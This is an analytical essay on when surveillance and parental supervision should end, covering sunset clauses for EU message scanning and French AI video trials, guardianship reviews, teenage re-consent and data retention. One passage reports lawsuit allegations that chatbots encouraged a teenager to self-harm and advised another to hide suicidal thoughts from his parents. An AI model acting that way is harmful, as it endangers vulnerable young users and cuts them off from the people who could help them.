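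If ChatGPT mistakes a 16-year-old for an adult, her parents will get a week's warning before the change if their accounts are linked. They cannot verify her age for her, only ask her to do it. If she agrees only after the change, the family may have to link the accounts again. Correcting the mistake therefore depends on the teenager, who may be happy with it and may be least willing to correct it when her parents are most worried about her.

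An age limit can also change, as Google's rule for leaving supervision at 13 has. Age limits are no use for ending the supervision of an 82-year-old, or of everyone who walks through a railway station. For a whole surveillance programme, legislators more often set an end date.

### Two surveillance powers with an end date

A sunset clause ends a power on a set date unless someone renews it. The EU used one when it let companies scan private messages for child sexual abuse material, and France used one when it let the police and transport operators analyse camera footage with AI. Both powers lapsed, and legislators revived them.

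| | EU message scanning | French video analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Original end date | 3 August 2024 | 31 March 2025 |
| Extended before it lapsed? | Yes, to 3 April 2026 | No |
| Lapsed | 3 April 2026 | 31 March 2025 |
| Revived until | 3 April 2028 | 31 December 2027, later 2030 |
| Change in scope | Excludes end-to-end encrypted messages | Covers more places and events |

#### Message scanning in the EU

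EU privacy rules protect the confidentiality of electronic messages. In 2021, Regulation 2021/1232 created a temporary exception that let companies scan messages for images of child sexual abuse and signs of an adult grooming a child. The exception was supposed to last three years, while the EU agreed a permanent law.

The EU did not agree a permanent law in time. Digital Policy Alert's *Applicability of the Derogation from ePrivacy Directive* notes that a second regulation moved the end date of the temporary rules to 3 April 2026. In its December 2023 report on the scanning of messages for child sexual abuse material, the European Commission concluded that the available data were insufficient to determine definitively whether the scanning was proportionate. The extension required companies to provide their figures in a structured format, which should make later evaluations easier.

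In December 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the exception by another two years, again as a bridge to the permanent law. According to the European Parliament's *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive*, Parliament wanted the exception to expire sooner, on 3 August 2027, and to let companies look for grooming or previously unknown material only after someone had made a concrete report. National governments supported the Commission's version unchanged, and Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on extending ePrivacy Directive derogation fail* reported that talks collapsed on 16 March 2026. Ten days later Parliament rejected the extension by 311 votes to 228, and the exception lapsed on 3 April.

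The exception returned less than four months later, when governments approved Parliament's amendments and adopted a new regulation on 23 July, according to the Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026). CADE Project's *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection of online child sexual abuse* reports that the exception now runs until 3 April 2028 but excludes end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read. Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026) gives WhatsApp and Signal as examples of exempt services. A company cannot read such messages on its own servers, so the main effect of the exclusion is to leave scanning on the user's phone without this legal cover.

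The lapse therefore gave Parliament some bargaining power. Governments accepted a limit on scanning that they had refused in March, but not the earlier end date Parliament wanted. As of December 2026, the temporary exception is still in force, and it now ends more than three and a half years later than originally planned.

#### Video surveillance in France

France passed its law in May 2023 to prepare for the Paris Olympics. It let AI analyse live footage from cameras at large sporting, recreational and cultural events, and in the public transport serving them. The software could look for eight things, including abandoned objects, weapons, fires and people in forbidden areas. The law banned facial recognition, required local authorisation for a month at a time, and ended the trial on 31 March 2025.

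Parliament also required an evaluation, and an independent committee delivered it two months before the end date. The Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025) found that the software was fairly good at detecting people in forbidden areas or moving the wrong way, but uneven at finding abandoned objects. It was very poor at detecting fires or fallen people, and once mistook a pavement for a person on the ground.

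Even correct alerts were rarely useful. During the Olympics, the Paris transport operator RATP received 2,085 alerts about intrusions, abandoned objects and crowding. About three-quarters were technically correct, but RATP considered only 14 relevant to its operations, or about one in 150. The national railway, SNCF, received 270 alerts about abandoned objects. Of these, 168 were false and another 81 were about cleaning equipment, leaving 21 that mattered. At the Cannes Film Festival, the system raised 37,194 alarms. Staff dealt with 25,639 of them, and none required anyone to go to the scene.

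Later tests in Cannes went better, after staff and the supplier adjusted the software. The committee also found no breach of constitutional or EU requirements on civil liberties. But it said that such a limited trial could not show whether AI video analysis was useful in general. It also said that whether to stop it, extend it or make it permanent was a political decision outside the committee's remit.

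A French Senate committee judged the trial's results too limited to justify either keeping the system or abandoning it, and concluded that the trial should continue. Its report, *Vidéoprotection algorithmique, sécurité privée* (2025), records one intervention on the ground by the Paris police and seven by SNCF as a result of the alerts. The trial had cost about €0.9 million and used around 800 cameras.

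The senators had some reason to want more evidence. The Games had brought so many police onto the streets that cameras had less to add, and most other events lasted only two or three days. But if weak results always justify another extension, the trial can end only when someone proves that the technology is useless. Because evidence was lacking, the senators also proposed longer deployments away from major events, which would mean watching more people.

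The first attempt to extend the trial failed for a different reason. Legislators had added the extension to a transport security bill, and on 24 April 2025 the Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws, ruled that it had no connection with that bill. La Quadrature du Net (2025), a digital rights group that opposes the technology, cites the ruling in a court filing. A document from the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of Parliament, shows that the trial had ended by then.

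The government tried again to extend the trial in its bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics, with an end date of 31 December 2027. *Amendement n° CL45* (Guitton, Bordes and colleagues, 2025) proposed ending the trial a year earlier, but the Assemblée nationale's law committee rejected it in December 2025. The lapse therefore lasted at least eight months. Another speaker in the Assemblée noted that the extension would end before the 2030 Games, and thought this appropriate because an experiment should not go on for ever.

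Parliament approved the extension to 2027, but within months the government sought a longer one through a new security bill, known as RIPOST, which would continue the trial to 2030. In June 2026 the law committee removed this extension by adopting *Amendement n°CL318*, in which Vicot, Saulignac and colleagues (2026) pointed to the evaluation. The government restored it in July. The Assemblée nationale's *Amendement n°907* (2026) sets an end date of 31 December 2030. It also widens the trial to include political events, such as international summits, and public places that face a lasting risk, such as tourist sites. The government argued that testing the software in more varied settings would help the final evaluation.

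RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance"* (2026) reported that the Constitutional Council upheld most of the law on 14 August. La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) says that authorisations at the new sites can last up to three months and that officials can renew them while the threat persists. As of December 2026, the trial therefore has permission to run until 2030, to protect places that may have nothing to do with the Olympics. La Quadrature du Net also asks whether the evaluation committee, whose report was the critics' main evidence, will continue.

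Both sunset clauses forced legislators to vote, whereas most parental controls never require a family to decide whether to keep them. But each vote gave supporters a chance to extend the power, and neither law specified a result that would end it. In the EU, the lapse led to a debate about what companies should be allowed to scan. In France, the lapse resulted from the deadline and a procedural mistake, and the trial later resumed, covering more people.

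### Review in adult guardianship

Unlike an end date that applies to everyone in a programme, a review can take into account whether a particular person still needs supervision. Courts have long experience of judging this in guardianship, in which a court appoints someone to make decisions for an adult who cannot make them. The guardian may control the adult's money or medical treatment, or decide where they live. Guardianship goes much further than most AI supervision, but its justification is similar and can also weaken if the person recovers or finds other help.

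#### The least restrictive alternative

In much of the US, courts deciding on guardianship must choose the least restrictive alternative, meaning the mildest measure that will meet the person's needs. If an 82-year-old forgets to pay her bills but otherwise copes, automatic payments may be enough. If they aren't, a court can give a guardian power over her money and leave her medical decisions to her.

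The Uniform Guardianship, Conservatorship, and Other Protective Arrangements Act, a model law that US experts completed in 2017, allows a court to appoint a guardian only on clear and convincing evidence that the person cannot meet her essential needs even with support, and that no less restrictive measure would do. The support the court must consider includes technology, so a fall detector that lets someone live safely at home could be the less restrictive alternative to guardianship.

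The same principle should apply to the detector. A sensor that reports only falls reveals much less than a camera in the living room. A button that she presses herself reveals even less, but it works only if she can reach it. When she recovers from a broken hip, her family could go back from the camera to the button. But while a court can order changes to a guardianship, usually no one oversees relatives who install a camera.

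#### Whether courts carry out the reviews

In periodic review, a guardian reports to the court, usually every year, on the person's condition and whether she still needs a guardian. The model law also requires the court to end a guardianship once the person presents enough initial evidence that it should end, unless someone proves that the grounds for it still exist. Only a few states have adopted the model law, and even under it a guardianship continues until somebody asks the court to act.

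It is therefore important that courts read the reports, and the evidence suggests that many have not. In 1987 Associated Press reporters examined more than 2,200 guardianship files from across the US and found annual accounts missing or incomplete in 48% of them. In a 2006 survey for AARP, which represents older Americans, Karp and Wood questioned people involved in guardianship courts. About two-fifths said nobody was assigned to visit adults under guardianship, and more than a third said nobody was assigned to check the guardians' reports.

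Those studies are old, and some courts have improved since. But in 2016 the US Government Accountability Office could not determine how many older adults had guardians because the data were so limited. Courts are unlikely to be reviewing every guardianship properly if they cannot count them.

An American guardianship can remain valid simply because nobody reviews it. England and Wales have a stricter rule for people who lack the capacity to agree to being confined in a care home or hospital. Under the Deprivation of Liberty Safeguards, an authorisation expires after at most 12 months, and the home or hospital needs a new assessment to continue the confinement.

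The assessments still run late. In 2022–23, English councils completed only 19% of applications within the legal limit of 21 days, and the average took 156 days. When an authorisation runs out, care staff keep the doors locked because the resident might wander into traffic, so she remains confined without the legal check that was supposed to protect her. An expiry date achieves little if nobody has time to do the assessment and nothing happens when the date passes.

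### What makes an end date work

#### Switching the system off

Surveillance can continue after the legal power to conduct it ends. The French evaluation committee urged the authorities to stop local councils and private organisations from using AI video analysis outside the trial. La Quadrature du Net reports that shops continue to install software that watches customers' movements, although France's highest administrative court and its data protection regulator have found it illegal.

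Software makes it easier to stop supervision in practice when it ends legally. A care home cannot safely unlock its doors at midnight just because a form has expired, but OpenAI can stop sending alerts to Nell's parents on the day she turns 18. A baby monitor company could use the birth date parents entered to switch off breathing alerts at 12 months, and the alerts would resume only if the parents chose to turn them back on. This would not settle what the company should do with the footage it already has.

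The shutdown also has to stop Nell's phone sending her location to the company, and not just hide it from her parents.

#### Proving that it is still needed

When supervision stops automatically, Nell's parents have to explain why it should go on. If it continues by default, Nell has to show that she no longer needs it, which is hard to do while she is under it.

Those who want to renew supervision should have to give a more specific reason than the danger, which may never go away. To renew its monitoring software, for example, a school should show how many pupils the software helped that staff would otherwise have missed, how many false alarms it raised and whether a milder measure would have worked as well.

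It helps to choose the standard before the results come in, because legislators could otherwise read the same report as a reason to stop or to continue. In France, Parliament could have said in 2023 that each kind of detection would end unless a certain number of every thousand alerts were useful. On the trial's figures, fire and fall detection would almost certainly have ended in 2025, while intrusion detection might have qualified for a longer test.

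This approach can put a useful system at a disadvantage if the situations it is meant for are rare. A year without a self-harm alert doesn't show that the function protected Nell, but her parents could still justify keeping it if a doctor thinks she is at high risk and independent tests show that the alerts work.

#### An evaluator with nothing to gain

The organisations that used the French software all wanted to keep it. The Senate gave weight to their view, which is useful evidence of how the software worked in practice. But a police force has little reason to give up a tool when other people bear the loss of privacy. The independent committee was more informative because it reported the false alarms and the tiny number of interventions, as well as that users were satisfied.

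To be independent, an evaluator needs enough time and access to data. The French committee had only a short period to study, much of it during an unusual event, and the police kept no statistics during the Olympics themselves. An evaluation must also arrive before the renewal vote to affect it. The committee did report before the deadline, so Parliament could have used its findings.

Families won't appoint an independent committee to decide about a phone like Nell's, but companies could help them by letting outside researchers test their alerts and by publishing how often the alerts are right. Parents could then base the decision to renew a function on more than the company's advertising and their own fears. When a school or care home monitors people, the evaluator should be someone who neither sells the system nor has to defend the decision to buy it.

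### When the danger outlasts the protection

The case against automatic expiry is that politicians and parents miss deadlines for reasons unrelated to safety. In April 2026 the EU's exception lapsed because its institutions could not agree, even though child abuse had not become less serious. The Commission says that reports of newly created abuse material have increased more than 200-fold in three years, and reports of grooming twelvefold. Better detection also produces more reports, so they are an imperfect measure of abuse, but nothing in them suggests that the danger has passed.

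EPP Group's *Immediate child protection online is essential but EPP continues fighting*, from the largest group in the European Parliament, claimed that as many as 55,000 reports a day went missing during the lapse. That figure looks too high, because the US centre that collects such reports from technology companies received 20.5 million from the whole world in 2024, or about 56,000 a day. Many reports concern images that the police already know. Even so, if a small fraction of the missing reports would have led investigators to a child being abused, the lapse did serious harm.

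That harm has to be weighed against the harm of supervision that nobody needs. One way to compare them is by how quickly someone would notice each mistake. If location sharing stops while the family still needs it, Nell's mother will probably find out the next time she opens the app. Sharing that nobody needs may go on for years, because nothing draws attention to it.

Suppose there is a 70% chance that the family still needs location sharing. A mistaken shutdown does them 5 units of harm a week and lasts one week, while needless sharing does Nell 1 unit of harm a week and lasts a year. The expected harm is 0.7 × 5 × 1, or 3.5 units, from switching it off and 0.3 × 1 × 52, or 15.6 units, from leaving it on. In this invented case the sharing should stop by default, even though the family probably still needs it, because they can quickly turn it on again.

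Parents don't expect to receive self-harm alerts, however, so they may not notice that the alerts have stopped. If the other numbers stayed the same but a mistaken shutdown lasted all year, the expected harm would rise to 182 units, and missing a suicide risk would do far more than 5 units of harm a week. Self-harm alerts should therefore not end because someone overlooked an email.

In Nell's case, the company could contact both her and her parents a month before the end date and again on the day. If nobody replied, it could keep the self-harm alert on for one more month, tell them so, and then switch it off. Location sharing and topic lists would stop on the original date. Legislators could likewise allow a single short extension when negotiations fail, on the existing terms and with no power to widen the surveillance.

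## Asking for consent again as the child matures

An end date makes Nell's parents decide whether to go on supervising her, and they could also ask Nell. She was 9 when they turned on location sharing, and whatever she said then is a poor guide to what she would say at 14. When medical researchers ask people who joined a study as children whether they agree to continue as adults, they call it "re-consent". *When Children Become Adults*, an article about stored tissue samples, calls this a misnomer because the parents gave the original consent, as Nell's parents did for her crib camera.

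### Who can agree at each age

The power to agree usually passes from the parent alone to parent and child together, and then to the young person alone. The middle stage is most formal in medical research, where a child's agreement is called assent. According to *Participant engagement and involvement in longitudinal cohort studies*, a few studies that follow children from birth start asking for assent at age 8 or 9, and most start at about 12 or 13, but a parent must also consent. In most of the countries the paper covers, the young person's consent is enough from age 16.

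The law on online services stops requiring a parent's consent at a single age, with no middle stage. Under Article 8 of the GDPR, a company that relies on consent to use a child's data needs a parent's authorisation until the child is 16, but each country can lower that age to as little as 13. Germany kept 16, France chose 15, and Sweden and the UK chose 13. In the United States, COPPA requires a parent's consent before a company collects personal data online from a child under 13.

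| Age | Data use by online services | Medical treatment in England | Long-term research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 13 | Parent | Parent, unless the child understands enough | Parent, sometimes with the child's assent |
| 13 to 15 | Child in the UK; varies in the EU; COPPA no longer applies in the US | Child, if she understands enough; otherwise parent | Parent and child |
| 16 and 17 | Child | Child | Child, in most countries covered |
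| 18 and over | The adult | The adult | The adult, whom many studies ask afresh |

These ages of digital consent determine whether a company needs a parent's permission to use a child's data, not whether a parent may supervise the child. For example, a 13-year-old in Leeds can agree to a social media company's use of her data, but her father can still tell her to delete the app.

English law has a more flexible test for medical decisions. In the early 1980s Victoria Gillick tried to stop doctors from giving her daughters contraception without her agreement while they were under 16. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, ruled against her in 1985 by three votes to two. Under the Gillick test, a child under 16 can consent to treatment if she has enough understanding and intelligence to grasp fully what it involves. The test applies to one decision at a time, so a girl might be able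 to consent to a plaster cast but not to heart surgery. It is weaker for refusals, and English courts have overruled teenagers who refused treatment they needed to stay alive.

Parents don't have to apply the Gillick test before turning on an app, but it suits supervision well because it lets them judge each function separately. At 13, Nell probably understands what it means for her mother to see her location on a map. She may not understand what a model could infer from a year of her chats, and few adults would either. The ICO's guidance for companies is similar. A&O Shearman's *ICO updates guidance on using children's information* explains that a company should assess whether the child can understand what she is agreeing to. If it can't assess her individually, it should consider her age and how complicated the matter is.

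Teenagers may understand more than these ages suggest. *Adolescent Assent and Reconsent for Biobanking* (Kasperbauer and Halverson, 2021) describes a study by McGregor and Ott that used a standard interview to test whether people aged 12 to 24 could understand and reason about donating samples to a biobank, which stores them for research. After allowing for health literacy and family wealth, the researchers found no significant difference in capacity between the younger and older participants. But a calm interview about a blood sample is an easy setting. Kasperbauer and Halverson add that adolescents don't always use their abilities well, and that their values are still changing. So a 13-year-old can make a real decision to agree, but that decision may no longer reflect her values when she is 16.

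### Google's rule for leaving supervision

Google's Family Link app lets parents approve apps, limit screen time and see where a child's device is. When Google first offered it for teenagers, Android Authority reported that both the parent and the teenager had to agree, and that the teenager could switch it off.

Under Google's earlier rules, younger children got the same freedom when they turned 13, or the equivalent age in their country. The child and a parent received an email shortly before the birthday. The child could then take over the account, which turned off the parents' controls and stopped location sharing until the child chose to restart it. A child who was not ready could select "Ask me later", and supervision would continue.

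#### The complaint of January 2026

Melissa McKay, who runs the Digital Childhood Institute, a US child safety group, learned of this rule when Google emailed her 12-year-old son. The email, quoted in The Independent's *Google accused of ‘grooming’ 13-year-old by telling them to ditch parental controls*, told him that at 13 he could update his account "to get access to more Google apps and services". On LinkedIn, McKay accused Google of treating parents as "a temporary inconvenience to be outgrown" and called the practice grooming for engagement, data and profit.

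She also objected to what Google told her as a parent. *Google changes key parental control setting in wake of high-profile criticism* (2026), a Mashable article republished by Creative Collaboration, reports that her son's email linked to instructions for removing supervision, while hers linked to an explanation of the age requirements for Google accounts. She said she would have skipped over her email if she had not already been looking into Google's policies. She had complained about them to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, the year before.

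Mashable reports that Google announced a new rule on Monday 12 January, the same date that *Google accused of emailing teenager, telling him how to remove parental controls* (Munim, 2026) gives for McKay's post. Google said it had planned the change for some time. That is believable, because a large company rarely rewrites a worldwide rule in a day, though McKay's complaint may have affected the timing.

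Google now requires a parent's approval before anyone under 18 can leave supervision, though some of its help pages have continued to describe the older rule that a teenager could leave without approval. Parents can end supervision at any time without the child's approval. A child who ignores the email stays under supervision, as before.

#### Arguments for and against the change

McKay's strongest objection is that Google was the one asking. Google had a commercial interest in the answer, since a child who took over the account could use more of its services and could turn on personalised advertising once old enough. Mashable also noted that teenagers who managed their own accounts could pay with a card added before they turned 13. A company with such an interest should not be the one that tells a child he is ready to take over the account. The NSPCC, a British children's charity, argued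 more moderately, telling The Independent that children develop differently, so parents should decide with their child when the controls change.

Google gave a similar reason for the new rule. Kate Charlet, its head of privacy, safety and security, wrote that supervision would now last until both parent and teenager "feel ready for the next step". But the rule lets parents decide alone. Nell's parents can end supervision when she wants to keep it, or continue it when she is 17 and wants to stop, however capable she is.

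The old rule gave teenagers some protection that the new one removes. A 16-year-old whose father uses her location to control her now needs his permission to leave supervision. Under the old rule she could leave without it, although he would find out. Even in ordinary families, parents have less reason to negotiate with a teenager who cannot leave without their permission.

Both rules treat very different functions as one decision. Children should not lose every limit on spending and apps with a single click at 13, or still need permission to stop sharing their location at 17. Google already has separate settings for these functions, so it could have kept parental approval for purchases at 13 and let the child decide about location at 15 or 16.

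### What research studies learned by asking again

Medical researchers have more experience than technology companies of asking people to confirm what their parents agreed to. The Avon Longitudinal Study of Parents and Children (ALSPAC) recruited women in and around Bristol who were due to give birth in 1991 and 1992, and has followed their children ever since. When the children turned 18, ALSPAC asked them to enrol in their own right. It also asked permission to link their data to official records of their health, education, earnings and any crimes.

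#### Most people did not answer

Boyd, Tilling and colleagues (2015), in *Professionally designed information materials and telephone reminders improved consent response rates*, tested different ways of asking 1,950 of these young adults for consent. Only 41% returned the form, though all had recently taken part in the study. Of those who replied, 96% agreed to enrol, but about 92% allowed the use of their health records and only 84% allowed the use of their financial records. A single yes-or-no question would have hidden some of these objections.

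A postcard sent in advance made no difference to whether people replied, and a professionally designed information pack helped a little at most. Phone reminders worked better. Among people who had not yet replied, 23% of those assigned to a phone reminder did so, compared with 17% of those sent another postcard. Phone reminders made the most difference for people who had left school with fewer good grades. None of these methods measurably changed what people decided.

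Other requests had similar results. ALSPAC wrote to 12,385 people about health records, and nearly three-quarters did not respond, according to *Using Data Linkage to Investigate Inconsistent Reporting of Self-Harm and Questionnaire Non-Response*. *An Update From the Pediatric Proton Consortium Registry* describes a much smaller group, 28 patients at a Boston hospital who turned 18 while on a US register of children treated with proton radiotherapy. The figures for criminal records come from *The potential for linking cohort participants to official criminal records* (Boyd, Teyhan and colleagues, 2022).

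| Request | People asked | Agreed | Refused | Did not reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALSPAC, health records | 12,385 | 24% | 3% | 72% |
| ALSPAC, criminal records (by 2019) | 13,239 | 38% | 4% | 58% |
| Proton therapy register | 28 | 21% | 7% | 71% |

Outright refusal was rare everywhere and silence was the most common response, so how a study treats silence matters more than how it words the question.

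#### How studies treated silence

The Boston hospital first removed patients who had not replied after three attempts to reach them. The register lost 20 of its 28 new adults this way, and the hospital's ethics board then allowed patients who did not reply to stay enrolled. ALSPAC similarly first promised to link records only for people who said yes, but later wrote that it would link them unless people objected. When the Ministry of Justice searched for criminal records in 2013, about 60% of the 7,361 people whose details it received had never answered. ALSPAC got the results back without names and could not connect them to individuals.

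Boyd and Teyhan's team had a scientific reason for this. The silent group came from poorer families on average. At 17, they were about twice as likely to report a caution, conviction or other involvement with the courts as those who agreed. A study that included only those who said yes would have underestimated crime. The team also wrote that the linkage was apparently acceptable to participants, since only 4% had opted out. But this assumes that everyone who threw the letter away had no objection. Among people who gave an answer about criminal records, nearly 9% refused.

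Biobanks have different policies on samples from people they cannot reach, and Kasperbauer and Halverson describe several American examples. Boston Children's Hospital allows no new research on the samples, though *Development of the Precision Link Biobank at Boston Children’s Hospital* explains that work on data the hospital has already shared can continue. Vanderbilt University keeps samples unless the person withdraws. Most of the hospitals in one genetics network removed identifying details and kept the samples, but one asked participants aged 13 to 17 in advance whether to keep or destroy their samples if it later lost touch with them. That hospital discarded samples from participants who had been under 13 and whom it could not find at 18.

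Young people's views are divided. In a Canadian survey of 211 adolescents, 55% considered it important to be asked again as adults, but 54% would let the biobank keep using their samples if it could not reach them. Kearsley-Fleet, Leslie and colleagues (2026), in *Opinions on contributing data to research studies*, surveyed 57 British adults who had developed arthritis as children. Of the 56 who answered a question about researchers' continued use of their medical records, 45% wanted to decide for themselves, while half were happy for the use to continue or assumed that it already did. The survey was small, and more than half of the respondents were 45 or older. The researchers warn that people may mistake a genuine request for a scam.

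#### Why supervision should treat silence differently

The scientific argument for treating silence as consent does not apply to supervision. If a health study loses a third of its participants, its results may mislead doctors and harm other patients, but Nell can stop sharing her location without making anyone else's map less accurate. Most research also uses a person's records to study groups, whereas supervision gives information about Nell to people who can act on it.

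Chatbot companies also have less excuse than biobanks for failing to get an answer, because they can ask Nell in the app the next time she opens it. A biobank may have only an address from ten years ago.

### Why a yes may mean little

Even an explicit yes is weak evidence of agreement if the child could lose something by saying no. Nell's parents probably pay for her phone, and she would know they could take it away even if they never threatened to. The Belgian 15-year-old who would find it hard to refuse his mother described the same pressure. The ICO now tells organisations to consider imbalances of power when they rely on a child's consent. That helps with pressure from the company, but the company can do little about pressure at home.

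Parents can dominate the conversation without meaning to. In studies of consent to genetic research reviewed by Kasperbauer and Halverson, parents did most of the talking, and adolescents mostly asked small practical questions. Asking Nell by herself first would be better than asking the family together.

#### Refusal as a sign of guilt

A teenager may also say yes because a no would look suspicious. In a hypothetical group of 100 teenagers whose parents ask whether tracking can continue, 10 are hiding something serious. Eight of those 10 refuse, and so do 18 of the other 90 because they want privacy. A refusal therefore gives a parent some reason to worry, because 8 of the 26 teenagers who refuse, or 31%, are hiding something serious, compared with 10% of the whole group.

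The teenagers can also work out that refusing looks suspicious. If 16 of the 18 who wanted only privacy agree in order to avoid suspicion, 8 of the remaining 10 refusals come from teenagers with something to hide. Refusing then looks even more suspicious, and almost everyone agrees to tracking that many of them don't want. Asking again has left the teenagers with nothing to hide worse off, because they now appear to have chosen the tracking.

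Supervision should end by default, so that nobody has to refuse it. If a location app stopped sharing every user's location at 16 and resumed only when the teenager turned sharing back on, having it off would be normal and would reveal little about her. Her parents could still press her to turn it back on, but they would have to raise the subject.

#### Prompts that nobody reads

Frequent requests for consent do not solve these problems, because people stop reading them. In one experiment, Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 people, mostly students, to join a fictitious social network. Three-quarters skipped the privacy policy, and 98% missed a clause in the terms of service that required them to hand over their first-born child as payment. A teenager who sees a monthly box asking whether she still agrees to supervision will learn to click it without reading.

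The ALSPAC trial also gives a reason for caution about reminders, which can increase the number of answers without making them better informed. The callers recorded very few questions about enrolment or the use of records.

#### Doing nothing

The GDPR does not accept silence or inactivity as consent, so a company that needs Nell's own agreement cannot infer it from an unread email. Under the EDPB's 2020 guidelines on consent, a company must tell a child who reaches the age of digital consent that she can confirm, change or withdraw what her parents agreed to. But if she does nothing, their consent remains valid, so Google's treatment of an ignored email resembles the regulators' position.

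This is convenient for families who are happy as they are. But a girl may stay silent because she wants supervision, because she didn't see the email, or because she is afraid to raise the subject. Confusing these reasons does little harm when the supervision is mild and easy to leave. It matters more under Google's present rule, because a girl who misses the email at 13 will need her parents' approval to leave at 17.

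### What a sound request would contain

The request should begin by explaining what the supervision has involved so far. At 14, Nell may have forgotten that the location app is running, or believe that her mother looks at it all day. The app could show her that her parents checked her location 31 times last month, mostly between four and six in the afternoon. She can then judge the supervision she really has. Her parents may also learn that they check her location much more often than they thought.

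The rest of the request would need to do the following:

- It asks about each function separately, so that she can accept some and refuse others.
- Her parents give a reason that applies to her now. "You come home alone on Thursdays after dark" is a reason, and "safety" is not.
- She answers in private before her parents do, and can choose to talk before anyone sees her answer.
- It offers a milder alternative, and the company does not take away unrelated features if she chooses it.
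- Her agreement lasts for a stated period, such as a year, and she can withdraw it as easily as she gave it.
- It explains what happens if she doesn't reply.

If the child doesn't reply to a request for consent, location sharing and topic lists should stop, as they would at an end date. A company could also copy the hospital that let teenagers choose in advance what would happen to their samples. At 13, Nell could decide whether her location sharing should stop or continue if she later overlooked a request.

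Asking for consent at 13 and 16, and again whenever the system changes, would probably be enough for most families. For example, Google added an AI assistant to Family Link on 1 December 2026. Parents can ask it to adjust controls or help them understand a child's screen time (Brooks, 2026, *Ask Family Link makes managing parental controls easier*). It may use only information that parents could already find. But a child who accepted a page of settings at 13 did not agree to an assistant that interprets her habits for her parents, and Google could ask her about it without waiting until she turns 16. At 18 the child decides, as with ChatGPT, where parents can only invite their adult child to link accounts again.

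Much of this can happen without software. In *Tech Tips for Parents this Digital Parenting Week*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital rights group, Collings (2026) recommends that parents and children draw up a digital safety plan together. A plan on the fridge has no legal force, but if Nell helped write it, she has a better chance of changing it than she would a settings page that only her parents can edit.

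### The case for parental control until 18

Many people think a teenager's consent is irrelevant. The America First Policy Institute, a US think tank founded by former officials of the first Trump administration, takes this view in *Child Safety Through Parental Authority*. It wants Congress and the states to require a custodial account, linked to a parent, whenever a minor uses a major chatbot. Parents would have the final say over the child's use of it until age 18. They could choose how closely to monitor, from weekly summaries to real-time alerts, and write their own content rules in a text box.

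Its evidence comes mainly from lawsuits. One concerns an autistic boy, J.F., whose parents had blocked apps rated above 12+. Character.AI had a 12+ rating, so he could download it at 15. According to the complaint, its chatbots encouraged him to cut himself and discouraged him from showing his parents the scars. The family of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, brought another. They allege that ChatGPT advised him against telling his mother about his suicidal thoughts, and that OpenAI's systems flagged over 300 of his messages for self-harm but no one told his parents.

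If these allegations are true, they show a serious weakness in relying on consent. A chatbot that encourages a teenager to keep secrets can also influence whether he agrees to let his parents know about it. J.F. might well have refused, partly because of the product that was harming him.

That is a good argument for alerts that minors cannot refuse when their lives may be in danger. It fits the English courts' approach to life-saving treatment, and it supports keeping Nell's self-harm alert after she has outgrown the map. She should know that the alert exists and what triggers it, but her parents should not need her permission for it while she is a minor. The argument for reading everything else she types is much weaker, because the parents in these cases lacked a warning, which can be given without a weekly summary of a 17-year-old's conversations.

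The Institute's proposed alerts go well beyond emergencies. The system would alert parents when it detected words such as "depression", "anxiety" or "sex". A pupil could trigger an alert by asking about the Great Depression or mentioning anxiety about an exam. A teenager who wanted to ask about contraception would soon learn to ask somewhere else. The proposal is better on disclosure. Companies would have to publish every quarter what risks to minors they had found and how often their safeguards had failed, which would help parents whatever their views on consent.

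#### App store consent laws

The Institute wants to build these accounts on a new kind of state law that requires app stores to verify ages and get a parent's consent. Texas has gone furthest with Senate Bill 2420, which requires a parent's consent before anyone under 18 can download an app or buy something inside one (Cobler and Nguyen, 2026, *Supreme Court lets Texas app age verification law stay in effect*). The law was due to take effect on 1 January 2026, but a federal judge blocked it in December 2025 as a probable violation of free speech. He compared it to making every bookshop check customers' ages at the door and turn away teenagers who don't have a parent's permission.

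Higher courts have so far let Texas enforce the law. In late May an appeals court allowed enforcement during the appeal, and Law360's *5th Circ. Unblocks Texas App Age-Check Law During Appeal* reported that the judges thought Texas was likely to win. On 6 July the Supreme Court declined to intervene and gave no reasons. Neither order settles whether the law is constitutional, and the appeals court planned a fast-tracked hearing for early August. Utah and Louisiana have passed similar laws, which had not taken effect when Cobler and Nguyen reported on the July order.

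Texas defends its law on fairly narrow grounds. According to MediaPost's *Texas Urges Court To Uphold Law Restricting App Downloads* (2026), the state's attorney general argued that it lets parents review the commercial transactions that companies propose to their children. Parents have a reasonable claim to a say in contracts and purchases, and approving a download doesn't reveal what a teenager later writes in the app. The Institute's plan would use the same age checks and parental links to monitor conversations. That new use would be a clear case of function creep unless legislators debated it separately.

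The Texas law also sorts minors into three age groups (under 13, 13 to 15, and 16 to 17) so that developers can label their apps, but it applies the same consent rule to all three. A 17-year-old who wants a bus timetable app needs a parent's approval, as a 7-year-old does, even though the app store will already know their age groups. Legislators who wanted parental control to loosen with age could use those groups, for instance by requiring consent only for purchases once a child turns 16.

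## Records and trained models that remain after supervision ends

Nell's parents unplug the crib camera on her first birthday, because the main reason for its breathing alert has passed. But the company may still have eight months of video, the scores its software calculated from that video, and a model trained on both. Ending supervision prevents new records but does not delete the old ones, whether it ends on a birthday, on a set date or because Nell refuses consent.

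| What remains | Nell's example | Who may have it | What deleting it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings | Video of her crib | The camera company, her parents | Erasing the files and their backups |
| Inferred labels | Nightly sleep scores | The camera company | A separate deletion, if the scores are in another database |
| Alert histories | Breathing alarms, later a self-harm warning | Companies, her parents' inboxes | Deletion by everyone who received the alert |
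| Copies | A clip sent to a grandparent, a test database | Relatives, engineers, suppliers | Finding every copy |
| Trained models | A sleep-analysis model | The company and its customers | Retraining or replacing the model |

The labels may matter more to Nell than the video, because anyone can read a score in a second, while no insurer would watch eight months of footage of a sleeping baby. Labels can also be wrong. In the hypothetical system where only 14% of self-harm alarms were correct, the other 86% of stored alarms would concern teenagers who had not needed help. A parent who gets a false alarm can talk to the teenager and discover the mistake, but someone who finds the alarm in a file four years later may well believe it.

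### What two baby monitor makers keep

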